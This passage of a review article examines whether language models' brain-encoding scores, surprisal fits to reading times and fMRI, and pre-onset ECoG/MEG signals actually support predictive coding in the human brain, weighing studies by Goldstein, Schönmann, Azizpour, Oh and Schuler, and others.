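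Another reply is that people may predict meanings instead of particular words. Someone who hears "After dinner he fell asleep on the" may expect a piece of furniture without expecting "sofa" more than "couch". GPT-2's last layer has to divide probability between the two words, so an earlier layer might match the listener's expectation better.

Antonello and Huth consider both possibilities very plausible, but they argue that predictive coding becomes too vague to test if its supporters dismiss measurable quantities such as next-word prediction as irrelevant. They accept that fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect predictions, but ask what supporters would say if perfect recordings still showed no benefit from the later layers. They also ask what result would then distinguish prediction from an absurd goal such as translation into German. They invite supporters to state the theory of conceptual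 prediction precisely enough to evaluate.

The idea that brain scores reflect conceptual prediction seems testable. Researchers could train a read-out on each layer to predict the meaning of the next few words, for example as the average of their GloVe vectors. They could then check whether the layers that do this best also have the highest brain scores. A match would make conceptual prediction more credible, but the same layers might also transfer best to other tasks, in which case generally useful features could still explain the result.

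Antonello and Huth say that none of their results are evidence against predictive coding. They object only to using encoding models as support for the theory. They think finding a neural circuit that encodes prediction as a goal of language learning would be strong evidence for the theory.

### Why the middle layers fit best

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) followed up the layer test in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, using six language models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and three speech models. They used fMRI from three people who each heard about 20 hours of podcasts, and ECoG from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast. The last layer of every language model predicted the next word best, but brain scores peaked 40 to 70 percent of the way through the layers.

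They compared two explanations for the differences between layers. One was surprisal, which they calculated by training a linear read-out to predict the next word from each layer. The other was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a layer's states vary. A bent wire in a room, for instance, has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number can locate any point along it, even though each point has three coordinates. Earlier work had found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the layers where language models build abstract features of grammar and meaning.

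Cheng and colleagues then entered both measures into one regression, which is similar to computing a partial correlation. For fMRI, a layer whose intrinsic dimension was one standard deviation higher had a brain score 0.63 standard deviations higher, and surprisal added nothing (p = 0.99). For ECoG, both measures were significant, with coefficients of 0.97 for intrinsic dimension and 0.26 for surprisal. Taken at face value, the positive coefficient for surprisal means that among layers with equal intrinsic dimension, those that predicted words worse had higher brain scores.

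This is better evidence than a comparison of existing models, but neighbouring layers are similar, so the p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. In the three OPT models, layers with lower surprisal tended to have higher fMRI scores (correlations of −0.62 to −0.83), but there was no significant relation in the three Pythia models. Intrinsic dimension correlated with fMRI scores at 0.82 or more in five of the six models.

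Intrinsic dimension, like German translation, could correlate with brain prediction without explaining it. To test this, Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and transformed these vectors into features with increasingly high intrinsic dimension. The fMRI scores of these features levelled off at about 0.04, while layers of trained models with lower intrinsic dimension scored above 0.1. They conclude that high intrinsic dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, some of which also help to predict brain activity.

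They also trained a speech model directly on fMRI responses. Its brain score rose, as expected, and so did its intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning in its states. This experiment goes beyond correlation because it changed the brain score deliberately. It shows that information about meaning helps to fit brain responses, but because the model had never learned to predict words, it doesn't show how much next-word prediction contributes.

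In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did not find the same pattern. They compared brain recordings from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French with language models, mainly a multilingual version of BERT. Surprisal fell from layer to layer and intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12, but neither matched how brain scores changed across layers.

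Most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most of the 416 brain regions, so there was little difference for either measure to explain. Yang and colleagues gave the model only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average, while Cheng and colleagues used at least 256 tokens. With so little context, the middle layers may have been less able to build up the features that distinguish them from other layers. Yang and colleagues also caution that their result doesn't rule out prediction in the brain or in language models.

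### Looking at individual features

A brain score measures each layer as a whole, although different parts of the layer may predict different kinds of brain activity. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) examined these parts separately, using ECoG recordings from people listening to a story. A single number in a layer's state often responds to several unrelated things. When they analysed these numbers directly, the same ones seemed to matter for predicting activity across brain areas and at different times.

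They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given word. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. They combined this with Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero and so selects a few features for each electrode.

The features selected to predict activity in the superior temporal gyrus, which processes speech, differed from those selected for the inferior frontal gyrus. The selected features also differed before and after a word began. Two layers with the same average brain score could therefore get that score from different features, and the balance between prediction and general knowledge of language could vary by brain region and over time.

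Distinct sets of features alone do not show what the brain is doing with them. When two features carry similar information, Lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and small differences in noise can determine which. The separation would be most convincing if the same features were selected again in new listeners and other stories. Researchers would also have to test whether the features selected before a word begins specifically help predict that word, or represent the topic and grammar of what the listener has already heard.

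In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) offer more direct evidence about generality. They used high-resolution fMRI from eight people who heard 200 varied sentences. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the language model's states with about 32,000 features ordered from general to specific. The first features must roughly reconstruct those states on their own, and later ones add detail. In the language network, the encoding models relied disproportionately on the first 128 features, 0.4 percent of the total.

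This agrees with the idea that brains and language models share broad features of language. The features that recurred across voxels included descriptions of places, people and emotions. A related analysis, Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), found that features related to meaning recovered 94 percent of the best brain score.

But "general" means something different here than in Antonello and Huth's transfer score. Lepori and colleagues' general features are those that account for much of the variation within one model, and nobody has shown that these also transfer best to other tasks. Lepori and colleagues also acknowledge that fMRI results may be biased towards broad features, even if individual neurons respond to finer ones, because each voxel combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

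Lepori and colleagues also included in their encoding models each sentence's average surprisal, which is computed from the language model's next-word probabilities. Surprisal alone predicted brain activity relatively well in the frontal language areas, and in one of them, the middle frontal gyrus, adding the model's features brought no significant improvement. In the temporal areas, adding these features improved the predictions considerably. General features therefore seem to explain much of the fit in the temporal areas, while surprisal seems to explain most of it in at least one frontal area.

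## Surprisal and brain activity before a word is heard

Surprisal is only one number per word, but it is calculated from a model's next-word probabilities, so it is a more direct test of prediction than a brain score. Researchers have also used recordings with high time resolution to test whether brain activity just before a word begins carries information about that word.

### Surprisal and reading times

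According to a common theory, a word takes effort to process in proportion to its surprisal. Researchers usually test this by fitting a regression that predicts how long people spend reading each word from simple features such as word length, then adding surprisal and measuring how much the fit improves.

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that larger models within the same family had lower perplexity, but their surprisal fitted human reading times worse. They tested 17 models with up to 66 billion parameters, including four GPT-2 models, five GPT-Neo models and eight OPT models. The reading times came from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and from ten people whose eye movements researchers tracked while they read 67 newspaper editorials. Studies of smaller models had found that better language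 models fitted reading times better, as they should if people slow down at words they did not expect.

The trend towards a worse fit at lower perplexity does not hold between model families. The two smallest OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of the same size, and also fitted reading times better. The effect of lower perplexity may depend on how a model achieves it.

To find the cause, Oh and Schuler looked at which words' reading times the regressions predicted poorly. With surprisal from larger models, the regressions predicted reading times that were too short for nouns, adjectives and especially names, and too long for function words such as conjunctions.

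An invented example shows how the two errors are connected. Suppose readers spend an extra 60 milliseconds on a rare surname and an extra 20 on "could". A small model gives the surname 12 bits of surprisal and "could" 4 bits, so a rate of 5 milliseconds per bit fits both words exactly. A large model has learned more about people in the news and gives the surname only 6 bits and "could" 3. No single rate fits both of these values, and the best compromise, about 9.3 milliseconds per bit, predicts 56 milliseconds for the surname (too short) and 28 for "could" (too long). The large model therefore predicts the reading times less accurately, even though it predicts both words better.

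Oh and Schuler attribute the problem to the huge amount of text that large models train on and partly memorise. A model trained on thousands of articles about a minor politician can predict the politician's surname from the first half of a sentence, which few readers could do.

*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that surprisal from most models of current size fitted reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and that the fit got worse with further training. Before that point, the fit improved as perplexity fell, which would explain why studies of weaker models found the expected trend.

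In the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, brain scores peaked later, at about eight billion tokens. A model's internal states can therefore keep getting better at predicting brain activity after its surprisal has become less human-like.

### Surprisal and fMRI responses

In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) tested the same 17 models on brain recordings. One dataset came from 78 people who listened to the ten stories from the reading-time study, and the other was Pereira2018. Lin and Schuler fitted regressions to half of each dataset and reported how well the regressions predicted a held-out quarter. Besides surprisal, the regressions used only simple features such as word length or the position of a sentence in its passage.

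On Pereira2018, surprisal from larger models was significantly worse at predicting the held-out responses. On the stories, there was no significant trend in the held-out quarter, although there was one (p < 0.001) in another quarter set aside for exploration. The paper's title is therefore true of Pereira2018 but uncertain for the stories. Lin and Schuler describe the trend as one between perplexity and fit, but they plotted and tested model size. Perplexity and size are closely correlated within these model families, so this probably matters little, but it leaves open which of them is responsible for the trend.

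A weakness specific to the Pereira2018 result is that each fMRI response covers a whole sentence, but Lin and Schuler represented the sentence by the surprisal of its last word. This surprisal takes the earlier words into account, which is their reason for using it, but only as context for predicting the last word. A sentence with many surprising words can therefore have a low value if it ends predictably. Oh and Schuler had removed sentence-final words from their data on the ten stories. The average surprisal of all the words in a sentence would be a more natural choice, and it would be useful to know whether the trend holds with that measure.

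The 17 models also come from only three families, so a significance test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence. The reading-time finding is well supported. It is plausible that the finding extends to fMRI, but there is little evidence for this.

### One number or thousands

On the Pereira2018 dataset, Lin, Zhu and Schuler found that larger models had higher brain scores, while Lin and Schuler found that surprisal from larger models fitted worse. The two results are compatible because the regressions have very different numbers of free parameters.

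A regression on surprisal fits only one weight, the size of the brain's response per bit, so it can't correct the error when a model gives a surname too high a probability. A regression on internal states fits a separate weight for each of several thousand numbers. A large model's states might represent both how rare the surname is in general and how likely it is in this article. The regression can then use the general rarity and give no weight to the likelihood in the article, which depends on expert knowledge. Adding knowledge that people lack can therefore make a model's surprisal a worse predictor of brain activity without removing anything useful from its internal states.

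Surprisal is also calculated from the model's output, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that brain scores peak in the middle layers.

A fit based on surprisal measures whether people are surprised by the same words that a model gives low probability, while a brain score measures whether the model's states contain information that varies with the brain's response. As perplexity falls, one measure can improve while the other worsens, so the two trends don't contradict each other.

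The decline for surprisal counts against a simple version of the argument from brain scores, in which a model that predicts words better is more like the brain because its predictions are more like the brain's. It is not evidence against prediction in the brain. If people predict words, their expectations reflect what they know, and the predictions of a model that knows much more will be a poor substitute for theirs.

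### Looking for the next word before it begins

Even a perfect fit between surprisal and brain activity would not show for certain that the brain predicts words, because the response comes after the word. It could reflect how hard the word is to fit into the sentence, even if the brain made no guess beforehand. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, note that surprisal began as a measure of this kind of difficulty. Activity before the word begins seems to offer a clearer test of prediction.

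*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of this kind. Nine epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words while ECoG recorded their brain activity. The main analysis used 160 of the 1,339 electrodes, all in the left hemisphere and all with reliable responses to words.

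Goldstein and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each electrode at each of 161 moments, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. Each regression predicted the electrode's activity from the word's GloVe vector. The correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out words peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, as expected for a response to hearing it, but it was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began. They conclude that the brain represents words before a person hears them.

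They also showed that people can predict some of the podcast's words when asked to. Other participants read the transcript and guessed each next word, which gave 50 guesses per word. On average, 28 percent of guesses were right, compared with 6 percent for always guessing "the". The share of correct guesses for a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave that word.

When GPT-2 guessed the next word wrongly, brain activity before the word matched the vector for the wrong guess better than the vector for the actual word. After the word began, activity matched the actual word better. The results were similar with people's guesses. Goldstein and colleagues say this "unequivocally disentangles" prediction from the comprehension that follows.

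In a separate analysis, a neural network could identify upcoming words from the recordings better than chance from about one second before they began.

Goldstein and colleagues write in their methods section that they split the words at random into training and test data, which would raise the problem of leakage between neighbouring moments. But in an open review of the work by Hadidi and colleagues, Nastase, who co-wrote the Goldstein study, lists it among those with contiguous splits. Either way, leakage does not explain the main result, because Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, found the same early signal in the podcast recordings after separating training and test data in time.

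Other evidence suggested that the brain anticipates words further ahead. As Azizpour and colleagues describe it, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) predicted fMRI responses to stories from vectors for the current words, and the predictions improved when they added vectors for upcoming words. Frontal areas seemed to anticipate words further ahead than areas that handle earlier stages of processing. However, each fMRI sample covered about 1.5 seconds of speech, so it is difficult to tell a forecast from a response to words that share a topic.

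### How neighbouring words imitate prediction

Schönmann and colleagues argue that the early signal could appear even if the brain never predicts anything, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. "Holmes" often follows "Sherlock", "tree" fits with "pine", and "goes" follows "he" but not "they". The vector for "Holmes" therefore indicates that the previous word was probably "Sherlock", and a regression can use it to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". Because that response occurs before "Holmes" begins, it looks as if the brain is anticipating "Holmes".

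Suppose a listener's brain responds only to words already heard. A word's vector correlates at 0.3 with some property of the previous word, and the brain's response to the previous word correlates at 0.2 with that property. In the simplest case, these correlations multiply, so the vector will correlate at 0.06 with brain activity before the word begins.

The same reasoning explains why the early signal should be stronger for predictable words, which researchers had taken as a second sign of prediction. By Bayes' rule, the link between two neighbouring words A and B is equally strong in both directions:

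p(B | A) / p(B) = p(A | B) / p(A)

If "Holmes" is 500 times more likely than usual after "Sherlock", then "Sherlock" is 500 times more likely than usual before "Holmes". A word that people can easily predict from its context therefore tends to give the regression more information about that context.

To test the argument, Schönmann and colleagues first looked for both signs in magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings. Their main dataset came from three people who each listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories, or 85,719 words. A second dataset had 27 people but only about an hour of speech each.

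The early signal appeared in both datasets with GPT-2 vectors, GloVe vectors and even random vectors, which give each word its own arbitrary list of numbers. In the three Holmes listeners, the early signal was 17, 25 and 46 percent stronger for words that a larger GPT-2 model had guessed correctly. These differences in correlation were small, between 0.004 and 0.011.

The researchers then replaced the brain recordings with signals that cannot predict anything and ran the same analysis. One replacement was the sequence of word vectors. At each moment, they used the regression to predict the vector of the word being spoken from the vector of a later word. GPT-2's vectors are a poor control because they come from a model that predicts the next word, so GloVe and the random vectors are the informative cases.

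The other replacement was the sound of the speech. Nine numbers described each word's average loudness overall and in eight frequency bands. The vector for "Holmes" can help to predict the sound of "Sherlock" just before it, even though a recording can't anticipate the next word.

| Signal to be predicted | Early signal | Stronger for predictable words |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, three Holmes listeners | Yes | Yes |
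| MEG, 27 listeners | Yes | Not reliably |
| GloVe vectors of earlier words | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the Holmes audiobook | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the podcast | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of the stories heard by the 27 listeners | Yes | No |

Both signs appeared in signals that involve no prediction, including the sound of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Schönmann and colleagues did not reanalyse the ECoG recordings, so their findings show that the podcast could have produced such results, but not how much of the original signal it produced.

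In the dataset with 27 listeners, the effect of predictability was absent from the sound and unreliable in brain activity. The speech was computer-generated, and its designers had reduced the usual acoustic links between words. Schönmann and colleagues take this match between sound and brain activity as support for their explanation. The match is suggestive, but each listener provided less than a tenth as much data as a listener in the Holmes dataset, and the brain recordings may have been too noisy to show a small effect. The measure of sound was also worse because it included the pauses between words.

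### Why the corrections fall short

Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated that relationships between neighbouring words might confound their results, and had tried several corrections. In one, they used random vectors and removed repeated word pairs, so that the regression could not learn that "Holmes" follows "Sherlock". The early signal remained, which they took as evidence of prediction.

Schönmann and colleagues applied this correction to the sound of the speech. It removed about half the words in the Holmes stories and a fifth of those in the podcast, but the early signal remained in the sound too. This is probably because different pairs can still follow a pattern. "The dog", "a dog" and "my dog" are three different pairs, but in each, a short, usually unstressed word precedes "dog". The regression can learn this even from random vectors, because they still identify "dog".

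A stricter correction, residualisation, removes from each word's vector everything that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector:

x̃ₜ = xₜ − B xₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the original vector, B holds the regression weights, and x̃ₜ is what remains after the regression. Goldstein and colleagues had used a simpler version of this method. As intended, the corrected vectors no longer predicted the previous word vectors. But they still predicted the sound before a word, and predicted it better for predictable words, in both sets of natural speech.

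The correction may leave some early signal because it only removes correlations with the previous word's vector. The corrected vector is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of that vector's numbers, so if the previous word's sound were such a sum, the correction would remove the early signal at that word. But sound also depends on things the vector leaves out, such as how quickly a speaker says "the" in a particular phrase, and the next word can still carry information about those things. Brain responses surely depend on things the vector leaves out too, so the correction can also leave an early signal in brain data.

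Azizpour and colleagues removed the influence of the previous eight words instead of one, and the early brain signal hardly changed. They conclude that similarity between neighbouring vectors cannot explain the signal. That is a fair conclusion about the vectors, but the links that remain in speech itself could still explain the signal, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

The analysis of wrong guesses may have the same problem. GPT-2 derives its guess from the preceding words, so even a wrong guess is related to them, often more closely than the word that was actually spoken. The guess's vector could therefore predict the brain's response to those earlier words better than the spoken word's vector does. Researchers could check this by using the wrong guesses to predict the podcast's sound.

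### What would count as prediction

After all the corrections, an early signal remains in both the brain and the sound. Schönmann and colleagues propose counting the signal as evidence of prediction only if it is stronger in the brain than in a system that cannot predict. In their response to eLife's reviews of *Stimulus dependencies*, they report that the early correlations for the podcast's sound were higher than those published for the brain.

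This standard is demanding and arguably unfair. A sound file has almost no noise, while brain recordings have a great deal, which lowers every correlation, so even a brain that predicted words could easily show weaker correlations than the sound. A fairer comparison would be a simulated listener who responds only to words already heard, with enough noise added to match the real correlations after a word begins. If real brains still showed stronger correlations than the simulation before a word begins, prediction would be a good explanation.

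One reviewer raised a more basic objection, asking why sensitivity to which words go together shouldn't count as prediction, since people learn these links too. Schönmann and colleagues answer that a system can contain the links without generating an expectation, as a sound recording does. The distinction is sound, but a brain that does predict would use the same regularities that make the test ambiguous. Schönmann and colleagues accept this and say explicitly that their results challenge the method and do not show that the brain doesn't predict.

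Azizpour and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity by examining what the early signal consists of. Using the Holmes and podcast recordings, they fitted a regression to activity about 300 milliseconds after a word began, then tested it on earlier activity. If the brain activates its representation of a word in advance, the same weights should work before the word begins. The weights worked only in a narrow window just before the word, which accounted for at most 400 milliseconds of the early signal.

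An eLife reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* objected that the brain might represent an expected word differently from a heard one. The test therefore rules out only one form of prediction. Azizpour and colleagues replied by pointing to another of their analyses, in which they added the next word's vector to the current word's vector. This should help predict brain activity if the brain represents the next word in any form that a linear regression can use. It helped only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, by which time listeners were typically hearing the next word. The previous word's vector helped straight away.

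This is what we would expect if a word's vector predicts earlier activity only through its link to earlier words, because the next word's vector would then add nothing once the regression included the current word's. But Goldstein and colleagues had reported that, for the podcast, adding the upcoming word's vector to the previous word's improved predictions of brain activity before the upcoming word began.

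The choice of vectors could explain the conflict. Goldstein and colleagues used random vectors of 50 numbers for this test, far too few for a linear model to distinguish all the words in the podcast. The upcoming word's vector may have helped by supplying information about the previous word that was missing from the previous word's own vector. Azizpour and colleagues used GPT-2 and GloVe vectors, which represent similar words similarly and so lose less information. However, their paper gives few significance tests, which another reviewer also complained about, and they could have missed a small improvement.

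Antonello (2026) sides with the critics, as in earlier work with Huth, in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary published with the study by Schönmann and colleagues. The commentary says the early signal may be a mirage and calls for experiments that intervene on the cause instead of relying on correlations. The new study differs from the original mainly in the signals that Schönmann and colleagues tried to predict. The commentary contrasts the original study's contextual vectors with the new study's simpler ones, but Goldstein and colleagues had also found the early signal with GloVe and random vectors.

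Goldstein's group still cited predictions before word onset as a finding in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025). That paper predates the final version of the critique and is not a reply to it. The strongest defence in their original study is probably the analysis of wrong guesses, but that analysis also most needs a control.

### What the early signal could say about perplexity

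If Goldstein and colleagues are right that the brain represents words before they are heard, that would support the claim that the brain predicts words. But it wouldn't explain why models with lower perplexity have higher brain scores, because the early signal also appears with GloVe vectors and even random ones, which don't come from a model that predicts the next word.

If Schönmann and colleagues are right, the claim about the brain loses one of its most direct pieces of evidence, but the correlation between perplexity and brain score does not change.

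Researchers could connect the two questions by testing whether models with lower perplexity predict the early signal better. Goldstein and colleagues did something similar when they replaced GloVe vectors with GPT-2 vectors, which improved predictions of brain activity up to four seconds before a word. But a GPT-2 vector also contains information about the preceding words, some of which the listener is hearing during those four seconds. A model that represents context better would tend to have lower perplexity and also predict the early signal better, even if the listener's brain did not predict upcoming words.
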